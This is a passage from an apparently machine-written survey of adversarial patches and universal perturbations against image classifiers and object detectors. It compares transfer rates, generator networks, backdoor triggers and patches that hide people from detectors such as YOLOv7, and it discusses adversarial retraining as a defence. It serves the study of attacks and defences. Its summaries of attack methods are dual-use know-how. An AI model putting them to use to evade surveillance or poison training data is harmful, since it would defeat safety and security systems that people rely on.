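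This is evidence against the saliency explanation but doesn't refute it. The calculation finds the pixels where a small change would most affect the classifier's answer, and these aren't necessarily the pixels that produced it. The patches were also much smaller than those of Brown and colleagues. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) describe the saliency claim as invalidated, but a page later they use it to explain why patches made for classifiers usually fail against object detectors.

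### Ready-made patches on classifiers their makers never used

Fitting a patch takes time, so *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten finished ones that researchers can paste into images to test any classifier. Each patch has its own target, such as "banana", "plate" or "electric guitar", and covers 5% of the image. Pintor and colleagues fitted the patches to three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, using only 20 images for each patch, and then tested 127 classifiers on 5,000 other images.

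In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied the same patches to ten classifiers, including two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny). They also added random noise, like that from a poor camera, to the patched images. The last column of the table gives the highest rate among three kinds of noise.

| Classifier | Used to fit the patches | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy with patch | Target label, patch | Target label, patch and noise |
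|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | yes | 66.6% | 10.5% | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| AlexNet | yes | 64.6% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 38.0% |
| VGG-16 | no | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% | 39.6% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 76.5% | 47.4% | 10.9% | 31.7% |
| Xception | no | 74.9% | 38.9% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| ResNet-50 | no | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | no | 78.1% | 51.6% | 4.5% | 31.2% |
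| ViT-B/16 | no | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | no | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% | 10.8% |

The patches transferred much better to new images than to new classifiers. Patches made from just twenty images forced the chosen label on a quarter to more than half of unseen images when the classifier was one of the original three. Pintor and colleagues' detailed results show the same difficulty with new classifiers, with success rates from 0.3% to 10.6% on twelve unseen ones.

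The patches still reduced accuracy on many of these classifiers. ResNet-50 lost 22 percentage points, although it gave the target label for only 7% of images. Any square that covers part of the picture would cause some of that loss, but Pintor and colleagues found that the fitted patches reduced accuracy more than random ones did. The patches also moved the target label up the classifiers' rankings without always making it the top prediction. GoogLeNet ranked the target first for 9% of test images and among its top ten labels for 48%.

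The three adversarially trained classifiers in the detailed results gave the target label at most 0.5% of the time, but each lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy. Their training protected them much better against the target label than against errors in general.

Noise made the patches more effective on every classifier in the table. Noise alone would rarely make a classifier give many images one particular label out of a thousand, so it presumably obscures the real object and gives the patch more influence over the label. A clean digital test can therefore understate how effective a patch is when image quality is poor.

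Position also matters, despite the averaging. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) moved the ready-made patches across ImageNet's validation images in steps of two pixels and counted any wrong label from ResNet-50 as a success. At a random position, the "plate" patch fooled the classifier on 39% of the images it had labelled correctly without the patch. For 84% of images, at least one position worked. An attacker could find that position only by trying the patch on the image itself, which a trace-agnostic attacker cannot do, so 39% is the relevant figure. The best-position figures are also lenient, because one success among thousands of attempts is enough. By this measure, even a version shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, 0.2% of the image, succeeded on 69% of images.

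The very low rates on transformers may be due more to the three old networks used to fit the patches than to transformers themselves. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) fitted a targeted perturbation to a single CLIP model. It forced the chosen label on 63.4% of images for vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and on up to 80% for the commercial models GPT-4 and Claude-3.5. The comparison is loose because this perturbation covered the whole image. But Huang and colleagues fitted universal patches to a collection of CLIP encoders, and those patches also worked on encoders outside the collection, which suggests that the choice of substitute model matters a great deal.

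In the related task of labelling every pixel of a street scene, patches still transfer poorly between networks. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that patches fitted to one network worked on unseen images but were of practical use only against that network. One patch reduced the score of the network it was fitted to from 0.90 to 0.79 and left the other networks almost unaffected.

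### How many toaster patches are there?

Brown and colleagues made several patches for the same target. They fitted some to different sets of classifiers and disguised others by making them resemble a tie-dye peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness, though Karmon and colleagues read Brown's plot as showing that they had to cover about 35% of the image to match a plain patch covering 10%.

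Patches that look very different can therefore share a target. But Brown and colleagues did not count how many patches they could make for one label, measure the distance between them, or train a classifier to resist one and test it against another. The tie-dye disguise is weak evidence of variety, since it may be decoration on top of the same toaster-like features. Karmon and colleagues noticed that their patches often resembled small versions of the target, with recognisable fur, eyes or outlines. If every patch for a label has to imitate that label's features, a classifier might learn to discount many of them at once.

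Karmon and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the claim of unlimited patches holds for "any" targeted task, at least when the patch is small. They made patches for 14 targets and found some targets much harder than others. On pictures of bananas, the "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability of 0.98, while the "volcano" patch gave its target only 0.06. The results also depended on the picture. On pictures of hatchets, the average probability was 0.50 for "baseball" and at most 0.07 for each of the other 13 targets. Finding even one good patch for a target like "volcano" is difficult when the patch covers 2% of the image.

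Kumar and Agarwal came somewhat closer to testing whether patches differ in effect. They trained detectors to tell images with one of the ten ready-made patches from clean images, then tested them on the other nine patches. Detectors that used VGG16's features worked best on the patch they had been trained with, reaching at least 97% accuracy on one image collection. Detectors that used a vision transformer's features did better on unfamiliar patches, so the patches evidently have something recognisable in common. But detecting a patch is easier than labelling the image correctly in spite of it. Each of the ten patches also has a different target, so the benchmark cannot show how many distinct patches exist for any one target.

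## Networks that generate many universal perturbations

Computing universal perturbations one at a time is slow, which is partly why early counts were so small. In 2017 several groups began training a second neural network, called a generator, to produce them in bulk. A generator turns a short list of random numbers into a perturbation, so each new list gives another perturbation almost instantly. This makes counting practical, but the count is informative only if the perturbations differ in some way that matters.

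### How a generator learns

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a generator network that turns 100 random numbers into a pattern the size of an image. They scaled each pattern to the maximum allowed perturbation strength, added it to a training image and ran the result through the classifier under attack. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and adjusted only the generator's, so that later patterns would fool the classifier more often. Because the random numbers change during training, the generator has to produce patterns that fool the classifier whichever numbers it receives.

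*NAG* ("Network for Adversary Generation"; Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator to turn ten random numbers into a perturbation. It adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. NAG replaces the second network with the classifier under attack. The generator has no sample perturbations to copy, because the only thing known in advance about a good perturbation is that it fools the classifier.

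This kind of training has a built-in problem. Let G(z) be the perturbation that the generator makes from the random numbers z, and let L(v) be the average loss over the sample images when they carry perturbation v. A low loss means that v fools the classifier on most of them. Training to fool the classifier, and nothing else, minimises the average of L(G(z)) over all z. If v* is the single best perturbation, then

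E[ L(G(z)) ] ≥ L(v*)

and a generator that outputs v* for every z reaches this minimum exactly. The objective gives no reward for variety, so a generator that ignores its random numbers is a perfect solution. GAN researchers call this failure mode collapse.

Partial collapse is harder to spot. Suppose that G(z) = v* + 0.001·w(z), where w(z) is some pattern that depends on z. Because z can take endlessly many values, the generator can produce endlessly many different outputs, but for practical purposes they are all the same as v*.

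Mopuri and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards variety. For an image x and two generated perturbations v₁ and v₂, their loss is in essence

−log(1 − q) − λ·d( F(x + v₁), F(x + v₂) )

Here q is the probability the classifier gives the image's original label after v₁ is added. F is the classifier's full list of label probabilities, d is the distance between two such lists, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term falls as the original label loses probability, and the second falls as the two perturbations push the same image towards different outputs.

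### Fooling rates on held-out images

The third generator needed no photographs. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, started from images of random noise and altered each one until the classifier assigned it to a chosen category with a confidence between 55% and 99%. They called the results "class impressions", made ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and trained the generator on them with a similar two-part loss.

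The table compares the three generators with the 2016 procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Each perturbation changes any pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and all the attacks are untargeted.

| Classifier | 2016 procedure | Hayes and Danezis | NAG | Class impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | – | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | – | 96.4% | 89.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 80.9% | 90.4% | 75.3% |
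| VGG-16 | 78.3% | – | 77.6% | 71.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 60.7% |

The figures for Hayes and Danezis are error rates, which include images that the classifier gets wrong anyway. Their VGG-19 mislabelled 29% of clean images, so the 84.6% makes their attack look stronger than it is when compared with the fooling rates in the other columns. They also tested on 10,000 held-out images, while the other columns use 50,000. When they ran the 2016 procedure on their own images, it reached an error rate of 82.3% on VGG-19, only slightly below their generator's.

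The NAG results add the most to the first claim. Each figure in that column is an average over 100 generated perturbations, and the standard deviation between perturbations was at most 2.8 percentage points. A seventh classifier, ResNet-50, brings the total to 700 perturbations. An attacker with such a generator could use almost any output without checking it first. On classifiers the generator had not trained against, the average fooling rate ranged from 47.1% to 81.3%. These results warrant some caution because Hayes and Danezis, who could not obtain the NAG code at the time, failed to replicate them.

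Class impressions did worse, especially on ResNet-152, but the test was stricter because the generator trained without any real photographs. Its perturbations still fooled the classifiers on 61% to 92% of real photographs, compared with 8% to 13% for random noise of the same size. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet photographs, so some information about real images presumably reached the generator through their weights.

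### What the diversity scores count

Hayes and Danezis did not include a term for variety in their loss and relied on the random input alone to vary the outputs. To check for variety, they compared pairs of outputs at successive stages of training against VGG-19, using mean squared error and structural similarity. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Structural similarity compares local patterns in a way meant to match human vision, and equals 1 for identical images. The squared error kept rising during training, while structural similarity started low, rose and never exceeded 0.8.

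Hayes and Danezis concluded that the perturbations were unique, though they acknowledged that the structural similarity was high. The rising squared error is weak evidence of uniqueness. Doubling the strength of two patterns quadruples the squared error between them without making them any less alike, and the strength of a generator's outputs can change during training.

They also compared a generator trained on changing random numbers with one trained on a single fixed list. The error rates were nearly equal, for example 66.6% and 66.1% for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, and they took this to mean that generating varied perturbations doesn't weaken the attack. But the error rates would also be nearly equal if the first generator produced only near-copies of one good perturbation.

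Both Mopuri teams measured variety by the labels that the fooled classifier assigned. They added ten generated perturbations to the 50,000 validation photographs and counted how many of the 1,000 labels were needed to cover 95% of VGG-F's predictions. The count was 257 for NAG and 212 for class impressions, compared with 173 for the 2016 procedure, so the predictions were less concentrated on dominant labels than before.

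This count is a poor measure of how much the perturbations differ from one another. Ten copies of one perturbation that scatters images over 257 labels would score 257, while ten perturbations that each send every image to a single label, different for each perturbation, would score only 10. Averaging the ten tallies mixes the spread of labels within each perturbation with the differences between perturbations, and only those differences matter for the number of distinct patterns.

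The score can also rise when perturbations fail, because images that keep their original labels are still counted. Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators against ResNet-50 with different weights on the variety term. A weight of 0.1 gave a fooling rate of 89.0% and a count of 253 labels, a weight of 1 gave 86.6% and 315, and a weight of 10 gave 76.3% and 348. Some of the extra labels at the highest weight may be correct ones, because almost a quarter of the images kept their labels.

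The pictures of NAG's outputs are better evidence of visual variety, because they look much less alike than repeated results of the 2016 procedure. Mopuri and colleagues also chose two lists of random numbers and generated perturbations at ten points on the line between them. The pattern changed smoothly along the line, and the fooling rate on ResNet-152 stayed high throughout.

The path contains infinitely many points, but neighbouring points give almost the same pattern. The generator takes only ten random numbers as input, so any given output can vary in at most ten independent ways, even though the image has about 150,000 values. Generators that took 50 or 100 random numbers fooled the classifiers about as often, and Mopuri and colleagues thought their outputs looked less varied.

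A more direct way to count a generator's distinct outputs already existed. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the chance that s samples contain no repeat is about

exp( −s(s − 1) / 2N )

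A sample of s outputs is likely to contain a repeat once s is around the square root of N, the number of distinct outputs. If samples of 20 pictures usually contain a duplicate, that suggests there are about 400 distinct outputs. Exact duplicates are rare in practice, so Arora and Zhang had a computer pick the 20 closest pairs and then judged by eye which were near-duplicates, as described in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018).

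If none of the 100 perturbations that Mopuri and colleagues drew for each classifier were near-duplicates, that would rule out fewer than about 1,650 equally likely patterns with 95% confidence. Ruling out fewer than 10,000 would take about 245 samples, which a generator can easily produce. The test would still need a rule for when two perturbations count as the same, and their appearance may not show whether they have the same effect.

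### Retraining against a whole generator

Retraining the classifier tests the effect more directly. Hayes and Danezis did this with VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, alternating for 20 rounds between training a generator against the classifier and retraining the classifier on the generator's output. Each retraining was enough for the classifier to label nearly all the altered images correctly, even though the generator could produce many perturbations. A Tor user who drew a new patch from one generator for each visit would therefore be poorly protected if the eavesdropper could train on that generator's output.

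A new generator trained against the updated classifier still succeeded. Its success rate fell by 25% between the first round and the last and then levelled off. Hayes and Danezis took this as evidence that adversarial training gives limited protection. But each round used examples from the latest generator, so the classifier may have lost its resistance to earlier ones. Pérolat and colleagues avoided this weakness by keeping every old perturbation in the training.

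Mopuri, Uppala and Babu also retrained a classifier for two passes through an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. The original generator's success rate fell only from 75.3% to 62.5%, and a new generator reached 68.7%. The classifier had barely learned to resist the perturbations in its training data, so its failure against new ones is weak evidence of how many distinct weaknesses it had.

### Perturbations for one fixed target

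The claim by Shan and colleagues is about targeted misclassification, whereas all the diversity scores above come from untargeted attacks. An untargeted generator can easily produce varied perturbations by aiming them at different wrong labels. If a classifier with 1,000 labels had exactly one effective perturbation for each label, an untargeted generator could produce 1,000 quite different patterns, even though there would be only one for any fixed target.

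NAG's variety term depends on this freedom. It rewards two perturbations for pushing the same image towards different label probabilities. If both perturbations give a target label a probability near 1, the distance between their label probabilities is close to zero, however different the perturbations look. Increasing that distance would require making one of them less effective. A targeted generator would need to measure variety somewhere else, for example in the classifier's inner layers.

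Hayes and Danezis also trained targeted generators. On CIFAR-10 they targeted each of the ten labels in turn, and for two of their three classifiers the success rate hardly depended on the label. On ImageNet they targeted three randomly chosen labels, "golf ball", "broccoli" and "stone wall", and reported success rates from 45% to 73% across three classifiers. The perturbations resembled their targets, and a golf ball's pattern was clearly visible in some. They reported squared error and structural similarity only for the untargeted generators, so they give no measure of how much the perturbations vary for a fixed target.

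Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained targeted generators for ten randomly chosen ImageNet labels. On average, a perturbation made Inception-v3 give the target label to 52.0% of the validation photographs, and the rate for "soccer ball" was 74.1%. These patterns also resembled their targets. Poursaeed and colleagues write that changing the generator's input yields a diverse set of perturbations, but they trained each generator on one fixed input and did not measure the variety.

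Park, Wei and colleagues studied the question directly in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They used ten broad categories, such as "bird", "feline" and "truck", each combining six ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-18 that labelled 95.7% of clean test images correctly. They computed several universal perturbations for the target "feline", each from a different starting point, and the results looked alike.

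They then added a penalty to force the perturbations apart, which pushed the classifier's internal responses to them, at several layers, towards right angles to one another. The new perturbations still looked similar, and mostly had the same motifs in different places. This was judged by eye, so it could have missed less visible variety, and the published comparison covers only one target. Still, it is the nearest thing to a test of the second claim on ordinary image classifiers, and the result suggests that there isn't a large supply of really different patterns.

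Other experiments by Park and colleagues support the visual impression. When they cut random squares out of a perturbation and tested each one alone, the squares that looked most like the target were the most effective. The recognisable motifs therefore produce much of the effect, and moving them around the image probably doesn't create a new kind of attack.

Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them horizontally or vertically, whereas image-specific ones fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. A pattern of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 shifted versions, counting those that wrap around the edges. Even if only a tenth of them remained effective, one pattern would give about 5,000 working perturbations.

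Park and colleagues also doubt that the low inner products between Moosavi-Dezfooli's five perturbations show diversity, because an inner product of pixel values may not be the right measure of similarity. They think different universal perturbations more likely have much the same content, because they carry so little useful information. Mopuri and colleagues likewise found that repeated runs of the 2016 procedure gave very similar results.

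Park and colleagues ran a further experiment to test whether universal perturbations contain useful information. They gave each training image a random target label and added a universal perturbation aimed at that label. They kept the images on which the attack worked, trained a new network on them with the false labels, and tested it on ordinary images. The perturbations were the only link between the training images and their labels, so any accuracy above the chance level of 10% had to come from features that the perturbations share with real members of the target category. The network reached 23.2% accuracy, compared with 74.5% when the experiment used image-specific perturbations.

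Increasing the number of different universal perturbations, or their visual variety, raised the accuracy only marginally. If each new perturbation had added new features of the target, the network should have learned more from a larger set. The experiment is indirect, because a perturbation might fool a classifier through features of little use for recognising real images.

One approach did produce more variety. Park and colleagues trained a network to distinguish all 60 narrow categories and targeted each of the six kinds of bird separately. One perturbation showed the outline of a chicken and another the neck of an ostrich, and the colours differed between species. These are six targets on a different network, so they don't count as six patterns for the label "bird". Still, the result suggests that the variety available for a label depends on how many kinds of things it covers. Park and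 colleagues leave open whether the classifier with broad labels could yield the same variety.

Newer work on patches has found the same resemblance to the target. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) describes 63 patches for 21 target products, three for each, started from plain grey, random noise and a reference image. All of them ended up close to the target product in colour. This compares patches with products rather than with each other, so the three patches for one product could still differ in shape or effect. Three attempts per target were also too few to reveal a limit on how many patches exist.

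### Many triggers for one backdoor

Better measurements for a fixed target exist for classifiers with a backdoor, which are a special case. An attacker who can tamper with the training data adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the images and labels those images with the target. The trained classifier then works normally unless an image contains the trigger. Like a universal patch, a trigger is a fixed pattern that works on unseen images, but the classifier was trained to respond to it.

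Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, built backdoors into CIFAR-10 classifiers using 3-by-3-pixel triggers placed at random positions. They then trained generators to find other triggers for the same target. To prevent collapse, they rewarded the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their spread. Without the reward, the outputs clustered at a few points, as expected from the argument about v*. When the reward was too large, the outputs spread so widely that many no longer worked.

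With a moderate reward, the generator found a continuous range of effective triggers, and sometimes several separate clusters. One classifier that had learned to respond to a checkerboard also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between. Many of the new triggers worked better than the original.

Qiao and colleagues also tested whether these triggers differ in effect. They made 51 classifiers, each with its own black-and-white trigger, and the triggers succeeded on 92.3% to 99.8% of images. For each classifier they found one working trigger by an ordinary search, retrained the classifier to ignore it, and tried the original trigger again. The original then succeeded on as few as 2.4% of images in some runs and as many as 51.4% in others. Two triggers for the same target can therefore differ enough that a classifier trained to ignore one is still fooled by the other on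 about half of images.

Retraining the classifiers on triggers sampled from the best generator reduced the original trigger's success rate to 3.4% on average and 5.9% at worst. Retraining on only ten triggers in total, sampled from three generators, still brought the rate below 9.1% for all 51 classifiers. Although the generators could produce endlessly many triggers, a handful represented them well enough for the classifier to learn to ignore the rest.

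It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary classifiers, because each of these backdoors came from a single trigger, and the variants may all be by-products of it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that classifiers trained on clean data also have "natural" backdoors, including one that caused every cat in the sample to be classified as a bird. That trigger only had to work on cats, which is easier than working on images of every kind.

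*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that, in a backdoored classifier, a perturbation optimised only to reach the target label might activate the backdoor or might be an unrelated adversarial example that produces the same label. The success rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the classifier's internal features.

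## An analysis of 375 patches against one object detector

Research on object detectors has produced a larger collection of patterns that all have the same aim and work without a backdoor in the network. An object detector draws boxes around the things in a photograph and gives each box a label and a confidence score. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) computed 375 patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv7 and asked what the patches have in common. They computed each patch in a separate search that started from random noise.

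The searches worked much like the one in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which produced a printed patch that hides the person holding it from a detector. This kind of search places a patch on people in many training photographs and adjusts it until the detector no longer registers an object there. The detector doesn't have to mistake the person for anything in particular, so this is not targeted misclassification, and the experiment bears only indirectly on the claim by Shan and colleagues.

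### Scoring a detector on new photographs

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision, or mAP. For mAP@.5, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Each correct box contributes the share of correct boxes among itself and all the boxes the detector was more confident in. The mAP is the average of these shares over all the people in the photographs, counting zero for anyone the detector missed.

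Suppose there are three people, and the detector draws a correct box, then a wrong one, then another correct one. The average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.56. If a patch hid the second person found, the score would fall to 0.33. The "mean" in mean average precision is an average over kinds of object, when there are several. The score depends on false boxes as well as missed people, so a drop of 0.27 doesn't mean that the detector missed 27% more of the people.

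Bayer and colleagues used the INRIA Person dataset, a small collection of photographs of people, and tested the patches on photographs they hadn't used for training. The detector scored 0.73 with no patch and 0.46 with the trained patches. It scored 0.74 with plain grey squares, so in this test the drop didn't come from covering people up.

This supports the first claim for one detector and one collection of photographs. The standard deviation across the 375 patches was only 0.03, which suggests that nearly every search succeeded. If all of them did, we can be 95% confident that the chance of another search of the same kind failing is below 0.8%. That is good evidence for the weakest version of the second claim, in which any new patch counts, but it doesn't show how much the patches differ.

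### Rebuilding the patches from shared components

Bayer and colleagues looked for common features with principal component analysis. This method treats each patch as a long list of pixel values, and therefore as a point in a space with one dimension for each value. It finds the direction in which the 375 points are most spread out, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is itself a picture, which they call an "eigenpatch". They then rebuilt every patch as a weighted sum of the first k eigenpatches:

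P̂ᵢ = λᵢ₁E₁ + λᵢ₂E₂ + … + λᵢₖEₖ

Here P̂ᵢ is the rebuilt version of patch i, Eⱼ is eigenpatch j, and λᵢⱼ is the weight of Eⱼ in patch i. With k = 8, eight numbers describe each patch. Rebuilding all 375 patches exactly takes at most 375 components. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had decomposed boundary normals in a similar way, but this analysis starts from finished patches.

The last column of the table compares the drop in score with the drop of 0.27 that the original patches caused.

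| Patch placed on people | mAP@.5 | Share of the original drop |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from 2 components | 0.63 | 37% |
| Rebuilt from 4 | 0.60 | 48% |
| Rebuilt from 8 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Rebuilt from 16, 32 or 64 | 0.57 | 59% |
| Rebuilt from 128 | 0.55 | 67% |
| Rebuilt from 256 | 0.51 | 81% |
| Original patches | 0.46 | 100% |

Eight shared components reproduce more than half of the effect, so the patches are far from being 375 unrelated patterns. The next 56 components add almost nothing. Even 256 components, over two-thirds of the maximum number, miss about a fifth of the effect, so much of a patch's strength must come from details it doesn't share with most of the others.

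The analysis does not show that the detector has 256 separate weaknesses. It ranks components by how much the pixels vary, regardless of how the detector responds, so a faint detail with a large effect may rank low. It also compares patches pixel by pixel, as an inner product does, so it misses motifs that two patches share in different places.

A second experiment in *Eigenpatches* supports the same conclusion. Bayer and colleagues computed the components from only two patches and used them to rebuild all 375. Every result was a blend of the same two patches, yet the average score was 0.52, nearly as low as with 256 components from the full set. A strong patch can therefore have a very short description. The extra components are needed to reproduce these particular 375 patches, but not to hide a person.

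Bayer and colleagues also divided the patches unevenly among five training configurations (175, 100, 50, 25 and 25), which differed in patch size, patch rotation and training schedule. The largest groups will have had the most influence on the shared components. YOLOv7 may be an unusual detector, too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested hiding patches on eleven detectors and found that YOLOv7 was the least affected. It kept an average precision of 65% under attack, compared with a mean of 31% across all eleven.

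### Descriptions that allow for curves

Principal components can only describe a flat subspace. If the effective patches lie on a curved surface, another method might describe them better with fewer numbers. *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the same 375 patches. It used two autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress each patch, here to two numbers, and reconstruct it from them. The journal version, Bayer (2025), added Isomap and locally linear embedding, which build a description from each patch's nearest neighbours.

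None of these methods came close to restoring the full effect. The detector scored 0.57 with the original patches, 0.70 with patches rebuilt from 64 principal components, 0.72 and 0.73 with the autoencoders, and 0.75 to 0.77 with the neighbour methods. The paper concludes that the more sophisticated methods have no advantage over principal components. The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders, which represented each patch with two numbers instead of 64. But an autoencoder can store a lot of information about the 375 patches in its weights, so its success with two numbers doesn't mean that patches vary in only two ways.

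These scores are not comparable with the 2023 scores, because the score without patches is now 0.96. Grey squares also lowered the score to 0.84 this time, so nearly a third of the original patches' effect came from just covering people.

A rebuilt patch's appearance can be a poor guide to how well it works. The journal version placed the rebuilt patches on a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional chart that puts similar items close together. On average, the patches from one version of Isomap lay closest to their originals, but they were the weakest in the attack. They had lost about three-quarters of the originals' advantage over a grey square.

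### Training on one patch and testing on 375

The follow-up also tested whether the patches differ in effect. It lists varying detection models among its aims, but all its results are for the smallest version of YOLOv7, and it varies the training data instead. Bayer and colleagues trained copies of the detector from scratch, either on INRIA or on CrowdHuman, a much larger collection of photographs of people. During training, each person had a 25% or 5% chance of carrying a patch. Some copies were trained with only one of the 375 patches and others with ten. The table gives mAP@.5 on INRIA's test photographs.

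| Training photographs | Patches in training | No patch | Grey squares | All 375 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | none | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| INRIA, 25% | one | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| INRIA, 25% | ten | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| CrowdHuman | none | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CrowdHuman, 25% | one | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| CrowdHuman, 25% | ten | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CrowdHuman | none (second run) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
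| CrowdHuman, 5% | one | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CrowdHuman, 5% | ten | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Other copies of the detector were trained on new patches sampled from the low-dimensional descriptions. They scored between 0.80 and 0.90 against the 375 original patches after training on INRIA, and between 0.90 and 0.97 after training on CrowdHuman. Training on thousands of varied sampled patches was therefore hardly better than training on one or ten real ones.

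Training on one patch gives resistance to nearly all 375, but this is weak evidence that the patches have similar effects. Retraining the detector without any patches was enough to stop them working, so adversarial training had very little left to defend against. On the original detector, the patches lowered the score to 0.57, compared with 0.84 for grey squares. On copies retrained without patches, they did no more harm than grey squares when the training data was CrowdHuman, and less when it was INRIA.

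This failure to transfer is notable because the new copies had the same design as the original. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), which tested older detectors, reports that its patches did transfer well to retrained models. Most of the evidence from YOLOv7 is discouraging for a defender who cannot see the classifier.

The other oddity is that the adversarially trained copies usually scored higher with patches than without. Bayer and colleagues suggest that these detectors use the patches "as a guidance". The patches appeared only on people during training, so the detector could learn to associate patches with people. On CrowdHuman, a copy trained with one patch did better when people carried any of the other 374, but the same or worse when they carried grey squares. The 375 patches evidently had something in common that the detector could recognize, but the experiment can't show that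 they all exploit the same weakness.

The patches' resemblance may also depend on their shared aim. In Kumar and Agarwal's patch-spotting test, every patch had a different target. The best spotters using a vision transformer's features were at least 94% accurate on the patch they had trained on, but on the other nine patches they averaged 80% on one image collection and 77% on another.

### Maps of other patch collections

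On the t-SNE maps of the 375 patches, those from the same training configuration tended to cluster. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, using 280 hiding patches, ten for each of 28 detectors. They compared the patches by their features in an image classifier instead of pixel by pixel. The patches clustered by detector family, and the ten for one small detector had visibly similar colours and shapes. In both collections, different kinds of patch came from changing the search conditions rather than repeating the search.

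Earlier work also found that patches tend to converge. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) gave each patch a random target to prevent many of them from converging on similar patterns that produce the same wrong label. Random targets can't be used when the attack has a fixed target. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang (2019) started patches from several different pictures, and all of them ended up looking like faces to the detector. With a different objective, however, Yang made equally successful patches that did not look like faces. Patches that achieve the same aim can therefore be more varied than repeated runs of one method suggest.

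Zheng and colleagues went further, collecting 94 types of patch from 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. They compared the image-feature statistics of patches from five of the methods. The three ordinary kinds were fairly similar, while the two designed to look natural, like a picture of a dog, differed more from them.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained three defences, which find patches in a photograph so that the system can remove them, on most of this collection. They tested the defences on two kinds of patch left out of the training. With one defence, the detector's average precision rose from 4% to 71% on the first kind and from 34% to 64% on the second. With another, it rose only from 18% to 22% and from 8% to 38%. Training on many kinds of patch helps against new kinds, but some new kinds evidently still act differently from those used in training, at least against some defences.

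### New patches against hardened detectors

Repeated retraining, which earlier studies used on classifiers, is a better test of whether patches differ in effect. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) did this with the newer detector YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. In each round, they computed one or three patches against the current detector and trained the next detector on them. They ran the experiment twice for each number of patches, training once on only the latest patches and once on all the patches so far. In each round, they also computed four more patches that they used only for testing.

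All the hardened detectors resisted unseen first-round patches better than the original detector, so resistance carried over to other patches from the same kind of search. But patches computed against the hardened detectors still worked. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, average precision was 0.59 without patches and 0.52 with grey squares, and the patches lowered it by up to another 0.16. On average, later patches did much more damage than first-round ones.

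As in the work of Pérolat and colleagues, the detectors' resistance depended on how they were trained. When each detector trained on only the latest three patches, it became worse at resisting patches from the previous round. This is direct evidence of the forgetting that may have affected the 2016 retraining test. Training on all earlier patches as well removed the problem and improved resistance overall, but the newest patches still kept the detectors from fully recovering. Training on a growing pool therefore seems to work less well for patches on detectors than it did for faint perturbations on CIFAR-100.

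In the versions that trained only on the latest patches, second-round patches did more damage than first-round patches to 21 ordinary detectors that had not been trained on patches. A search against a hardened detector can therefore find patches that the first search missed and that also work on other detectors. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute. Six generations were too few to show whether effective patches would eventually run out.

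## Blind perturbations of live network traffic

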